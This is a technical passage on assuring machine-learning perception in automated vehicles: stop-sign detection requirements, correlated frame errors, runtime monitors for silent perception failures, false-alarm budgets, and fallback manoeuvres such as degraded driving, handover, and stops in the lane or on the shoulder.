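Hawkins converts a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles into a permissible probability of missing any one sign. He gives no figures for this step. If, for example, the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car passed 500 stop signs in that distance, it could miss at most one sign in 500. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the same logic to a requirement that depends on detecting an intruding object. Perception can fail no more often than the limit on that requirement allows.

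The camera records each sign many times as the car approaches, so Hawkins next considers how many detections the decision software needs and how far away they must begin. He arrives at three requirements:

- The model must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
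- It must place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

An assessor can check the 80 m with the formula for stopping distance. A car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 32 m to stop, which leaves 3.4 seconds to detect the sign and react. From 90 km/h it would need 104 m. The 80 m is therefore enough in a town but not on a fast rural road, so the safety case has to state the maximum speed.

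The false-detection limit could mean either that the model must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, or that it must never report a false sign with a confidence above 99%. Under the first reading, a model that processes 30 frames a second may report a false stop sign about every three seconds. This is tolerable only if the decision software waits for several detections before it brakes.

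Hawkins then translates the three requirements into a single score for the developer. The model's *mean average precision* must be at least 0.90 for stop signs, and it must stay there across these conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
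| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The data requirements call for samples of every viable combination. The table allows 1,728 combinations and the data set has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take about 74,000 images, but the whole set contains about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur in practice, and Hawkins fills gaps, such as the shortage of heavy rain, with synthetic images. Even so, many combinations must have very few images or none.

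The images were also taken in Germany with a different camera, while the vehicle is meant for the United Kingdom. Hawkins removes the signs that UK roads don't have and argues that the cameras are comparable. The network's starting weights come from an autonomous truck. These shortcuts are reasonable, but each adds an assumption that the assessor has to examine.

For verification, people not involved in development assemble a separate data set with extra images of extreme conditions. They add haze to images to simulate fog. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

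### Why 95% of frames can still mean a missed sign

A model that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because successive frames show the same sign, with the same dirt on it, from nearly the same angle. The same applies if someone has altered the sign on purpose. If the model misses 5% of frames, the probability of ten misses in a row is therefore 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, only if misses in different frames are independent.

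Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards each of 20 stop signs, with a camera that takes 30 frames a second. It covers the last 80 m in 5.8 seconds, or about 173 frames. Three models can all detect the signs in 95% of those frames and still perform very differently:

| Where the missed frames fall | Result at 20 signs |
|---|---|
| At random | The car stops at all 20 |
| In the first 4 m of every approach | The car detects each sign from 76 m and stops at all 20 |
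| At one dirty sign, which the model misses in every frame | The car stops at 19 and drives past the other |

With the last model, the probability of missing a randomly chosen sign ten times in a row is 0.05, about 500 billion times what it would be if the errors were independent.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes an example of this problem in a simulated collision involving Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path around her position, then failed to detect her for a few frames and planned a new path that ignored her. When it detected her again, it was too late to avoid the collision.

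One way to deal with the problem is to write the requirement for a sequence of frames. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) requires a detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, because later software ignores changes that last a single frame. The wording has to make clear that this limit applies to any five successive frames, so that the detector can never miss two in a row. If the limit were only an average, a detector running at 30 frames a second could miss six in a row every second.

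*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the model's error rate for a function that keeps a car in its lane at 31 m/s. The error in the car's estimated position may exceed 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and the probability of errors persisting that long is limited to 6 in 10 billion. If errors were independent, a model that was wrong in 86% of frames would meet this limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead assume that an error becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts, and conclude that the model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames.

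The paper's figure matches a formula that multiplies the chance of an error by 1.05 with each further frame. The formula gives values above 1 after about 75 frames, so it is better read as a safety margin than as a description of how errors persist. The paper then sets the required accuracy at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors. This step is weaker because the paper justifies it by other safeguards in the design and by validation results, without showing the calculation.

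Systematic failures are treated separately. If a particular input or a gap in the data always causes an error, no limit on the error's average frequency makes it acceptable. Developers have to remove such failures, and if they can reproduce a failure during validation, they have to go back through the safety process.

Correlated errors also reduce the value of test data. The 173 frames from one approach amount to little more than one test. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one sign in 1,000, a team needs to test it on about 3,000 different signs without a miss, however many frames it has of each.

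### What a composite score can hide

Mean average precision combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real signs that it detects. Accepting detections with lower confidence scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where 1 is a perfect result, and mean average precision is usually the mean of this area over object classes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, as measured by *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

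A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never reports a false one can have the same composite score, 0.90, as one that finds every sign but has one false detection in ten. The first meets the requirement on the composite score but fails Hawkins's requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. The second is likely to cause unnecessary braking.

Averaging over classes can hide even more. A model that scored 0.95 on 42 classes of sign and zero on stop signs would still have a mean of 0.93. Hawkins avoids this by applying the limit specifically to stop signs, but a supplier's data sheet may give only the overall figure.

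Overlap between boxes is also a poor substitute for distance error. Suppose the software estimates the distance to a sign from the size of its box. At 80 m, a box that is 1.5% too small overlaps the true box almost perfectly but puts the sign 1.2 m too far away. With an overlap of 0.5, a common threshold for a correct detection, the estimate could be 33 m too long. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must show how the score relates to the distance requirement. An assessor should also ask for separate results on missed signs, false signs and position error, broken down by condition.

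Standard training methods have a similar weakness. Abrecht and colleagues point out that they give every example the same weight, whereas a safety engineer cares more about errors that could injure someone. Developers can give severe cases more weight or include more of them in the data. Hawkins's team also trains many candidate models and chooses one with the best balance between missed and false detections. That choice affects both safety goals from the hazard analysis, braking in time and not braking without cause, so the model developer shouldn't make it alone.

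### Which findings should trigger a fallback

The haze result is the clearest case for a fallback in the BSI example. Above a haze level of 0.5, the model no longer meets its requirement, so the developers must report this to the vehicle team. Hawkins suggests that the teams might then agree to allow driving only up to a certain level of fog. Since fog can thicken during a trip, the car also needs a fallback for fog above that level.

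Before anyone can build this, the vehicle team has to convert the haze level into something the car can measure, such as visibility in metres, and add a margin for measurement error. The haze level is a setting in an image-processing tool, and Hawkins doesn't say which of the four fog levels in his table it corresponds to.

The car can notice some of the model's known weaknesses while driving, but not others:

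| Finding | Can the car notice it while driving? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The score falls below 0.90 in thick fog | Yes, if it can estimate visibility | Exclude thick fog from the ODD and start the fallback when fog thickens |
| The software rejects images as too dark or noisy, or because the camera is damaged | Yes | Switch to a backup or enter a safe state |
| The model misses a certain kind of dirty sign | Not from the model's output, which looks the same as on a road without a sign | Retrain the model, or compare its output with a map |

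The requirements can specify what triggers a fallback state. Abbaspour and colleagues set such triggers for the software that decides whether a car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). If the software's confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, alerting the driver and slowing down. If the combined confidence from several sensors stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must enter a degraded mode with a lower maximum speed.

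The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an assessor should read such requirements together. If both thresholds apply to the same score, the lower confidence triggers the milder reaction, so the safe-state rule will always act first. The list also requires 99% of classifications to be correct and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours, so the second limit is far stricter.

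### The Apollo audit

Baidu publishes Apollo's code, so outsiders can check its design against safety requirements. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) does this for the perception system of Apollo 7.0 on a 3.4 km stretch of the A270 motorway in the Netherlands. The auditors described the road, carried out a hazard analysis and used fault trees to translate the vehicle's safety goals into goals for individual components. From these they derived 58 safety requirements, some for conventional software and some specific to machine learning, and found that the design met 38 of them.

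This audit covered the design, so it can't show how often Apollo would make an error on that road. A safeguard in the design may work badly, and a missing one may never matter on a short, simple route. Still, Apollo left about a third of the requirements unmet in a narrow operational design domain, where they should be comparatively easy to meet.

The auditors published their data in March 2022, and the result applies only to the version of Apollo they audited. The later work that produced the simulated collision with the pedestrian tested Apollo's behaviour but didn't repeat the audit. Because the auditors published their requirements and the reason for each verdict, an assessor could apply the same requirements to a newer release.

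## Detecting in operation that perception has failed

A fallback can start only after a component in the car has detected a problem. A loose camera cable is easy to detect because the images stop arriving. But when a detection model misses a pedestrian, it outputs the same list of objects as it would for an empty road. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) calls such a failure silent because the planner gets no sign that an object is missing.

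Runtime monitors check for perception problems while the car is driving. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts them by what they check: whether conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the model is likely to be wrong. The paper's experiment was on runway detection for aircraft, but the distinction also matters for cars, because a car on a familiar road at noon can pass the first two checks while its model fails to detect a person.

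### Checks on the sensor and the image

*Sensor health checks* detect faults in a sensor's data without interpreting the scene. The camera numbers each image and adds a time stamp and a checksum, and the receiving computer raises an alarm if an image is late, repeated or corrupted. These checks catch many electronic faults within a few frames and cause few false alarms. They miss mud on the lens because a muddy camera still delivers intact images on time.

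A *blockage check* looks for dirt, ice or water on the sensor. As the car drives, buildings and lane markings move across the image while mud on the sensor stays in place, so software can search for regions that never change. The check needs some driving time, so it doesn't work while the car is parked.

*Image-quality rejection* measures properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and discards images outside the range in which developers tested the model. It suits cases where noise or weather changes how a scene looks but not what it contains, which *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) calls covariate shift. The fog limit in the BSI stop-sign example would need this kind of check, and the US investigation of Tesla's visibility detection concerns the same ability.

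However, image quality is only loosely related to the model's errors. A detector may work well on images from a dark tunnel that fail the brightness check, but miss a person in a sharp, well-lit image because she is carrying a large mirror.

### Checks on the detected objects

*Plausibility and tracking checks* test whether the object list makes physical sense. If a pedestrian's position jumps 5 m between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, she would have to be moving at 50 m/s, so at least one detection is wrong. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that flags boxes of abnormal size or position, labels that flip between classes, and objects that disappear. The monitor might have caught the error in the simulated Apollo collision, where the pedestrian disappeared from the list for a few frames.

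People also disappear from view for ordinary reasons, such as walking behind a van. The monitor therefore has to estimate which areas the sensors can see, or it will raise many false alarms. It also can't flag the disappearance of an object that the model never detected.

*Comparing sensors* fills part of that gap. If lidar measures something upright in the lane 40 m ahead and the camera model detects nothing there, one of them is wrong, but with only two sensors the monitor can't tell which. Sensors differ in range and field of view, so the comparison should cover only objects that both ought to detect. Both can still miss the same object. For example, dark clothing at night can reduce both the contrast in the camera image and the strength of the lidar reflection.

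The car must also decide what to do about an object that only lidar has found. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the car can't use a simple laser signal to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and that stopping for everything the laser detects would make the car much less usable.

Measured results for this kind of monitor are scarce. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitor detected inconsistencies between different perception models, but the developers assessed it only qualitatively and had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback.

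### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

*Uncertainty estimates* indicate how far to trust a model's output. The simplest is the detector's own confidence score. Another method uses an ensemble of detectors, trained from different starting weights and all run on each image, and treats the spread of their outputs as uncertainty. This helps when only some of the detectors find a blurred pedestrian. If they all miss the pedestrian, their outputs match and the estimated uncertainty is low. Confidence scores have a similar limitation, because a detector that misses a pedestrian may produce no bounding box to score.

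An *out-of-distribution detector* raises an alarm when an input differs from the training data. One method stores the network's internal activations for the training images and measures the distance from a new image's activations to the nearest stored ones. The detector might flag a dog on the road if the training data had no class for dogs, or pedestrians in winter coats if developers collected all the images in summer.

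Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches, not by how many unfamiliar inputs it flags. A perception model may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail in a familiar one. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch agree that a network can be right about an image unlike any in its training data, but they expect more mistakes if it keeps receiving such images. An out-of-distribution alarm is therefore better evidence that the car has entered a risky environment than that the model has just missed someone.

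### Checks against a formal specification

A *formal specification* turns a requirement into a formula that software can evaluate while the car drives. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One of their examples is

*G*((distance < 30 m and pedestrian) ⟹ *F*[0, 0.1 s](confidence > 0.8)).

*G* means "at all times" and *F*[0, 0.1 s] means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever a pedestrian is within 30 m, the detector's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A software tool converts the formula into a small monitor program. An assessor can read the rule and check the program against it, which isn't possible with a neural network.

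Yang and Wang tested their framework, FAME, with the YOLOv4 camera detector in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian in a 30 m cone ahead of the car to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke this rule 31 times. FAME caught 29 of those failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs.

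These samples are small, so with 29 out of 31 detected, the true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 79% and 99%. For false alarms, Yang and Wang calculate an upper limit of 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, that limit would allow about two false alarms an hour. They give no false-alarm count for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, although false alarms are more likely there than on a clear day.

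Yang and Wang also defined failures by the same rule that the monitor checks. The 93.5% therefore mainly measures how well FAME enforces that rule, and a different rule could give a different set of failures. They compared FAME with the detector running without a monitor, which gave no warning in any of the 31 runs, so the test doesn't show whether FAME is better than other monitors.

In both failures that FAME missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only objects classified as pedestrians. In another run, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. FAME caught this because it had tracked her beforehand. If she had stepped into the road during the glare, FAME would have had no earlier track to compare with the detector's empty list of objects.

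### Monitors trained to predict errors

Another approach is to train a second model, the monitor, to predict the detector's mistakes. Developers run the detector on labelled data, mark each frame where it missed an object, and train the monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activations.

TRIM detects failures of a lidar detector using activations from four frames that span 1.5 seconds. Yatbaz and colleagues tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. In 918 of these frames, the detector had missed at least one road user in a strip reaching 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to each side. When set to catch 80% of those failures, the monitor also flagged 50% of the frames without a miss. When set to catch 95%, it flagged 76% of the frames without a miss, compared with 82% for a version that used only one frame. At the 95% setting, the monitor would flag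 nearly four fifths of the whole test set.

In the same test, a monitor based on the detector's confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so the highest confidence score in the frame is also higher. This was a crude use of confidence, and an ensemble might do better.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report a stronger result for cameras, though on everyday photographs instead of driving data. Their monitor, KGFP, compares the activations of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and rejects the image if the two don't match. They set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all 2,693 test photographs from the COCO data set, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs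 that KGFP accepted.

Three out-of-distribution detectors raised the figure only to about 65%, which supports Guérin and colleagues' objection. But the comparison favours KGFP, because Zimmermann and colleagues trained it on examples of the detector's errors and gave the other three only images without errors.

KGFP's advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as drawings, paintings and bad-weather photographs. The detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in the images that KGFP accepted, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. For bad-weather photographs, which are the most relevant to driving, KGFP raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues' own results therefore contradict their conclusion that KGFP also achieves 85% on new kinds of images.

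A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, report a monitor that missed only 3.1% of the frames with errors when they paired it with a common camera detector on the BDD100K driving data set, but they give no false-alarm rate. The monitor scored 0.72 on their measure of how well it separates good frames from bad ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that score, a monitor this sensitive probably also flags more than half of the good frames.

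These tests also count harmless misses. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates errors by their consequences, such as how hard the car would have to brake because of a missed object. On two driving data sets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. A monitor that ignored those errors would interrupt the drive less often. TRIM can't ignore them because its alarm doesn't identify the missing object.

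One way around the problem is to monitor the planned path. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor to predict whether a plan would lead to a collision, and made the car brake when the predicted risk was high. In simulated dangerous scenarios, this reduced one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. On real recordings, where collisions are much rarer, when the monitor was set to catch half of the colliding plans, 46.5% to 63.1% of its alarms were correct.

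### Why hardware diagnostic coverage does not carry over

ISO 26262 defines *diagnostic coverage* as the share of a hardware element's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. If a memory chip fails at 100 FIT (100 failures per billion hours) and its error-correcting code detects or controls 99 FIT, the coverage is 99% and 1 FIT remains. The standard's reference levels are 60% for low coverage, 90% for medium and 99% for high.

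The figure is meaningful because engineers can list a chip's failure modes, estimate how often each occurs, and inject faults to check that the mechanism responds. Nobody has such a list for a trained model, and its error rate depends on the scenes it processes. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misses caused by fog and 10% of those caused by unusual clothing. If fog causes four fifths of the misses in the test set and clothing causes the rest, the monitor catches 78% overall. On a route where fog causes only one fifth, the same monitor on the same detector catches 27%.

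High diagnostic coverage of hardware faults doesn't protect against the model's errors. In a lockstep computer, two processor cores run the same program and compare their results, which exposes most random faults in either core. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, both cores compute the same wrong answer and the comparison passes.

Yang and Wang argue that FAME provides the diagnostic coverage ISO 26262 requires, and that an ASIL B monitor could support an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function. But diagnostic coverage is a share of a failure rate, and their 93.5% is a share of failed runs in a mix of conditions they chose. ASIL decomposition also requires each element to satisfy the safety requirement alone, which a monitor that depends on the network's object list can't do for a pedestrian missing from that list. An assessor would learn more from a separate detection rate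 for each condition, such as fog, glare or unusual clothing, with the number of separate encounters behind each rate.

### The alarm budget

A monitor running at 10 frames a second checks 36,000 frames an hour. If it raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000, it raises 3.6 an hour, or 1,440 in a year of 400 driving hours. If each one caused hard braking, the monitor would repeatedly violate the safety goal of not braking without cause.

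Nearly all the alarms would also be false. If the detector dangerously missed an object once in 1,000 hours and the monitor caught every such miss, there would be 3,600 false alarms for each real one.

As in the earlier timing example, the monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts. How much this helps depends on whether false alarms in successive frames are independent. The last column below assumes that 3.6 false alarms begin each hour and that each has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame.

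| Alarms required in a row | Longest wait after a real failure | Distance at 25 m/s | False reactions if frames are independent | False reactions if alarms persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2.5 m | 3.6 an hour | 3.6 an hour |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 5 m | 1 in 2,800 hours | 3.2 an hour |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 1 in 28 million hours | 2.9 an hour |
| 10 | 1.0 s | 25 m | Practically none | 1.4 an hour |

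Real monitors are probably closer to the last column, because whatever causes a false alarm, such as a reflection on a wet road, is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

The wait also counts against the fault-tolerant time interval, which was 0.9 seconds for the example car on a wet road. The backup needs 0.4 seconds to take over, which leaves 0.5 seconds. Waiting for five alarms in a row would use all of that, so four is the most that leaves any margin. These waits assume that the monitor flags a real failure in every frame. If it flags only 80% of frames, independently of each other, three alarms in a row take nearly five frames on average. Requiring three alarms within any five frames would take less time but let through more false alarms.

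Developers can also start from the number of false reactions they will accept. At 10 frames a second, a limit of one unnecessary stop in 1,000 hours allows one false reaction in 36 million frames. At the same frame rate, KGFP's 5% setting would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour, and TRIM's 80% setting about 18,000. Requiring a few alarms in a row before reacting is unlikely to reduce false reactions enough to meet that limit.

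*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sets the goal that a monitor should make the system safer without making it less available. A monitor with such high false-alarm rates can't meet that goal if every alarm stops the car. It might still be useful for triggering a milder response, such as a longer following distance, or as one piece of evidence among several. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using TRIM alongside other evidence.

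### Why a trained monitor needs its own safety argument

A monitor like TRIM or KGFP is a trained model, so it can also fail silently. It must therefore go through the same ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle as the detector, from its own requirements to a list of the conditions in which it doesn't work.

The monitor learns from the errors that the detector made on a particular data set. If that data set has no pedestrians on electric scooters, the detector may miss them and the monitor will have had no examples of such misses. A monitor that uses only the detector's activations also can't detect a pedestrian whose presence doesn't change them. KGFP reduces this dependence on the detector's activations by adding a second image network, but running that network takes extra time, which Zimmermann and colleagues haven't measured. They also tested only natural anomalies and warn that an attacker might fool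 both networks.

The safety argument needs figures for the detector and monitor together. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of the misses, one pedestrian in 10,000 remains undetected. If rain raises the detector's miss rate to one in 100 and lowers the monitor's detection rate to 50%, one pedestrian in 200 remains undetected, which is 50 times as many. Retraining the detector changes both its errors and its activations, so developers have to test the pair again after every update and may have to retrain the monitor too.

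Adding a third trained model to supervise the monitor would repeat the problem. Ferreira and colleagues regard simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors, because a simple component is easier to make reliable. The doer/checker architecture, in which a simple checker supervises a complex component, relies on the same idea. A developer can base the main safety claim on simple checks, such as whether lidar detects an obstacle within braking distance, which an assessor can verify by conventional means. The trained monitor can then provide additional warnings. The safety case doesn't depend on the trained monitor catching every miss, but the simple checks have to cover the dangerous cases by themselves.

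## Choosing and building the fallback

After a monitor raises an alarm, the car can perform only the manoeuvres that its working parts still allow. A car with one failed side camera can usually keep driving, whereas one that has lost its main computer may only be able to brake. The table lists the options from most to least demanding.

| Option | What must still work | What typically goes wrong |
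|---|---|---|
| Continue in a degraded mode | The whole driving task, within tighter limits | Another part fails, or the car misjudges what it has lost |
| Hand over to a human | The whole driving task until the human takes over | The human responds late or badly |
| Pull off the road | Steering, brakes and a view in all directions, often for 20 seconds or more | There is no free shoulder, or the car hits someone while changing lanes |
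| Stop in the lane | Steering, brakes, lane position and a view ahead | Another vehicle runs into the back of the car |
| Stop straight ahead | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend |

The last three are minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs), the subject of ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO, 2024). The standard divides them into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops, but sets requirements and tests only for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. An early proposal, *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems* (BSI), had five types, including a stop in an adjacent lane and one in a parking lane. Part 2 covers the road-shoulder stop, which usually leaves the car in the safest place. The requirements for this stop are the least settled, as *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) still cites Part 2 as a draft.

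Under ISO's rules, a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) starts only when the automated driving system (ADS) can't continue the driving task, so a degraded mode doesn't count as one. Once the manoeuvre has started, the ADS can't return to normal driving by itself. The aim is to stop in the safest achievable way, even if this takes longer. The car may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in its lane.

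ISO left out how to detect failures and how to decide when to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has no agreed classification of the causes. Engineers have to define the trigger themselves. Under the one-way rule, a car that stops because of a false alarm cannot resume without human help. Weak or ambiguous alarms are therefore better suited to starting a degraded mode, which the car can leave by itself.

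### Continuing in a degraded mode

To use a degraded mode, the car has to detect which capabilities it has lost. Czarnecki's design has one monitor for the health of the components and another for the restricted operational domain, which is the set of conditions the car can still handle. A manager uses both to reconfigure the system.

The most important restriction is usually speed. Suppose the remaining sensors detect objects at distance *d*, the car needs *t* seconds before its brakes act, and it then slows at *a*. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is

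*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*) − *t*).

The example car needs 0.7 seconds to confirm a fault and switch to its backup. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within a detection range of 100 m from about 25.6 m/s, just above its normal speed of 25 m/s. If a failure cuts the range to 60 m, the maximum speed falls to 19.3 m/s (69 km/h), and at 40 m to 15.3 m/s (55 km/h).

Driving on is safer than stopping if the loss of sensing is well understood and the remaining sensors cover the road ahead, because a stationary car is an obstacle for everyone behind it. However, a car doing 55 km/h on a motorway is also an obstacle, and it has less backup if a second failure occurs. A degraded mode therefore needs a limit on time or distance as well as speed, such as "leave at the next exit".

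The car can also misjudge its own condition. A camera may stop sending images because its cable is loose, which doesn't affect the other cameras, or because water has entered a shared connector, in which case the others may also stop within minutes.

### Handing over to a human

At Level 3, the car can prompt the fallback-ready user to take over. This works best for problems the car can detect in advance, such as roadworks marked on its map a kilometre ahead. It works badly for sudden failures because the car must keep driving until the user has control.

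Measured takeover times vary widely with study design. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 people in a driving simulator at 113 km/h (70 mph) and asked them to resume control when nothing was urgent. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car moving at 25 m/s would travel 48 m in the shortest of those times and 643 m in the longest.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took over faster on average in urgent situations, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. But in *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave simulator drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle, and those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse.

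A designer should plan for the slow end of the range rather than the average, because some drivers take 20 seconds. Drivers on the road may be even slower than those in simulators, who know they are being watched and few of whom fall asleep. Regulations set their own minimum times, but a car can't safely wait for the driver if its perception can last only another five seconds.

The car must therefore be ready to stop itself if the user doesn't respond to a request to take over. ISO lists a user's failure to respond among the events that start an MRM, and its standard also has requirements for cases where a person takes over during the manoeuvre. In the Level 4 example car, nobody on board is expected to drive, so the engineer can't count on a handover.

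### Pulling off the road

Kröger and Brettin judge that stopping on the hard shoulder is usually least risky, especially on a motorway, where the speed difference between a stationary car and the traffic is greatest. They consider stopping in the lane less critical in towns, because traffic is slower and drivers are used to seeing stopped vehicles.

Reaching the shoulder requires much more perception than stopping in the lane. Suppose the example car is in the left lane of a three-lane road, slows to 20 m/s, and needs three sideways moves of 5 seconds each to reach the shoulder. It then brakes to a stop at 2 m/s², which takes 10 seconds. After the car has slowed to 20 m/s, the manoeuvre takes 25 seconds and covers 400 m. A vehicle approaching from behind at 30 m/s in the lane the car is entering gains 50 m on it during a single lane change, so the car must detect vehicles well behind it.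 If it has lost its rear sensors, staying in the lane may be safer.

The car may also have no shoulder to stop on. Bridges, tunnels and roadworks often lack one, and another broken-down vehicle may occupy the space. Kröger and Brettin argue that the operational design domain (ODD) should perhaps exclude a stretch of road if the only available stop there would leave the car at unacceptable risk, even if the car can handle the road when everything works. They add that a fleet could run out of shoulder space if several vehicles had to stop at once.

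### Stopping in the lane

The stopping distance is again *v*²/2*a*, and the car takes *v*/*a* seconds to cover it.

| Speed | Deceleration | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 2 m/s² | 12.5 s | 156 m |
| 25 m/s | 4 m/s² | 6.3 s | 78 m |
| 25 m/s | 7 m/s² | 3.6 s | 45 m |
| 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 2 m/s² | 18 s | 324 m |
| 36 m/s | 4 m/s² | 9 s | 162 m |
| 36 m/s | 7 m/s² | 5.1 s | 93 m |

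The 7 m/s² rows are close to the physical limit. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses 7.06 m/s² as a car's maximum deceleration on a dry road. Its test scheme rates situations behind a leading vehicle as high-risk if they require braking at more than 4.03 m/s², so braking at 4 m/s² is firm but short of an emergency stop.

Including the 0.7 seconds needed to detect the fault and switch over, stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 96 m, just within the car's 100 m detection range. Stopping from 36 m/s takes 187 m, so a car with the same sensors should not travel at that speed.

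The car also has to perceive its surroundings until it stops. Three seconds into the stop from 25 m/s, it is still moving at 13 m/s, fast enough to kill a pedestrian who steps out, and it needs another 21 m to stop. If perception has failed completely, the car can follow a stored path instead. While everything works, the planner computes a path to a standstill several times a second and sends it to the brake and steering controllers. If the planner then stops sending paths, the controllers follow the last one using wheel-speed and rotation sensors.

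A stored path is based on the scene at the time it was stored, so it can keep the car in its lane on a known bend but can't respond to a vehicle that cuts in afterwards. Errors in following the path also accumulate. If the car's heading is off by one degree, the car will be 1.4 m to the side after 78 m, which can put a wheel in the next lane.

The danger from behind depends mostly on how closely people follow. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated what happens if a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. They took about 186,000 starting situations from drone recordings of a straight urban road. In the simpler of their two driver models, the follower brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s² after a fixed reaction time:

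| Follower's reaction time | Collisions if the car in front brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2.0 s | 49% | 19% |

When both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they collide if the follower's time gap is shorter than her reaction time. The middle column therefore mostly measures how many drivers on that road followed at less than 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. It isn't a crash rate, because many of the situations are successive frames of the same two vehicles, the simulated follower can't steer around the car ahead, and the simulation leaves out how often a connection fails.

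Comparing the two columns is more useful. At a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, halving the deceleration cut collisions by more than three quarters. However, it also doubles the stopping distance, from 28 m to 57 m at 50 km/h, which is dangerous if the car can't see what is ahead. An in-lane stop should therefore be gentle when the car's remaining perception can confirm that the road ahead is clear, and firmer when it can't.

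### Stopping straight ahead

In a straight stop, the car brakes without steering. This is the only option left if the car can't locate its lane or can't steer. A straight stop is never better than an in-lane stop that the car could still perform.

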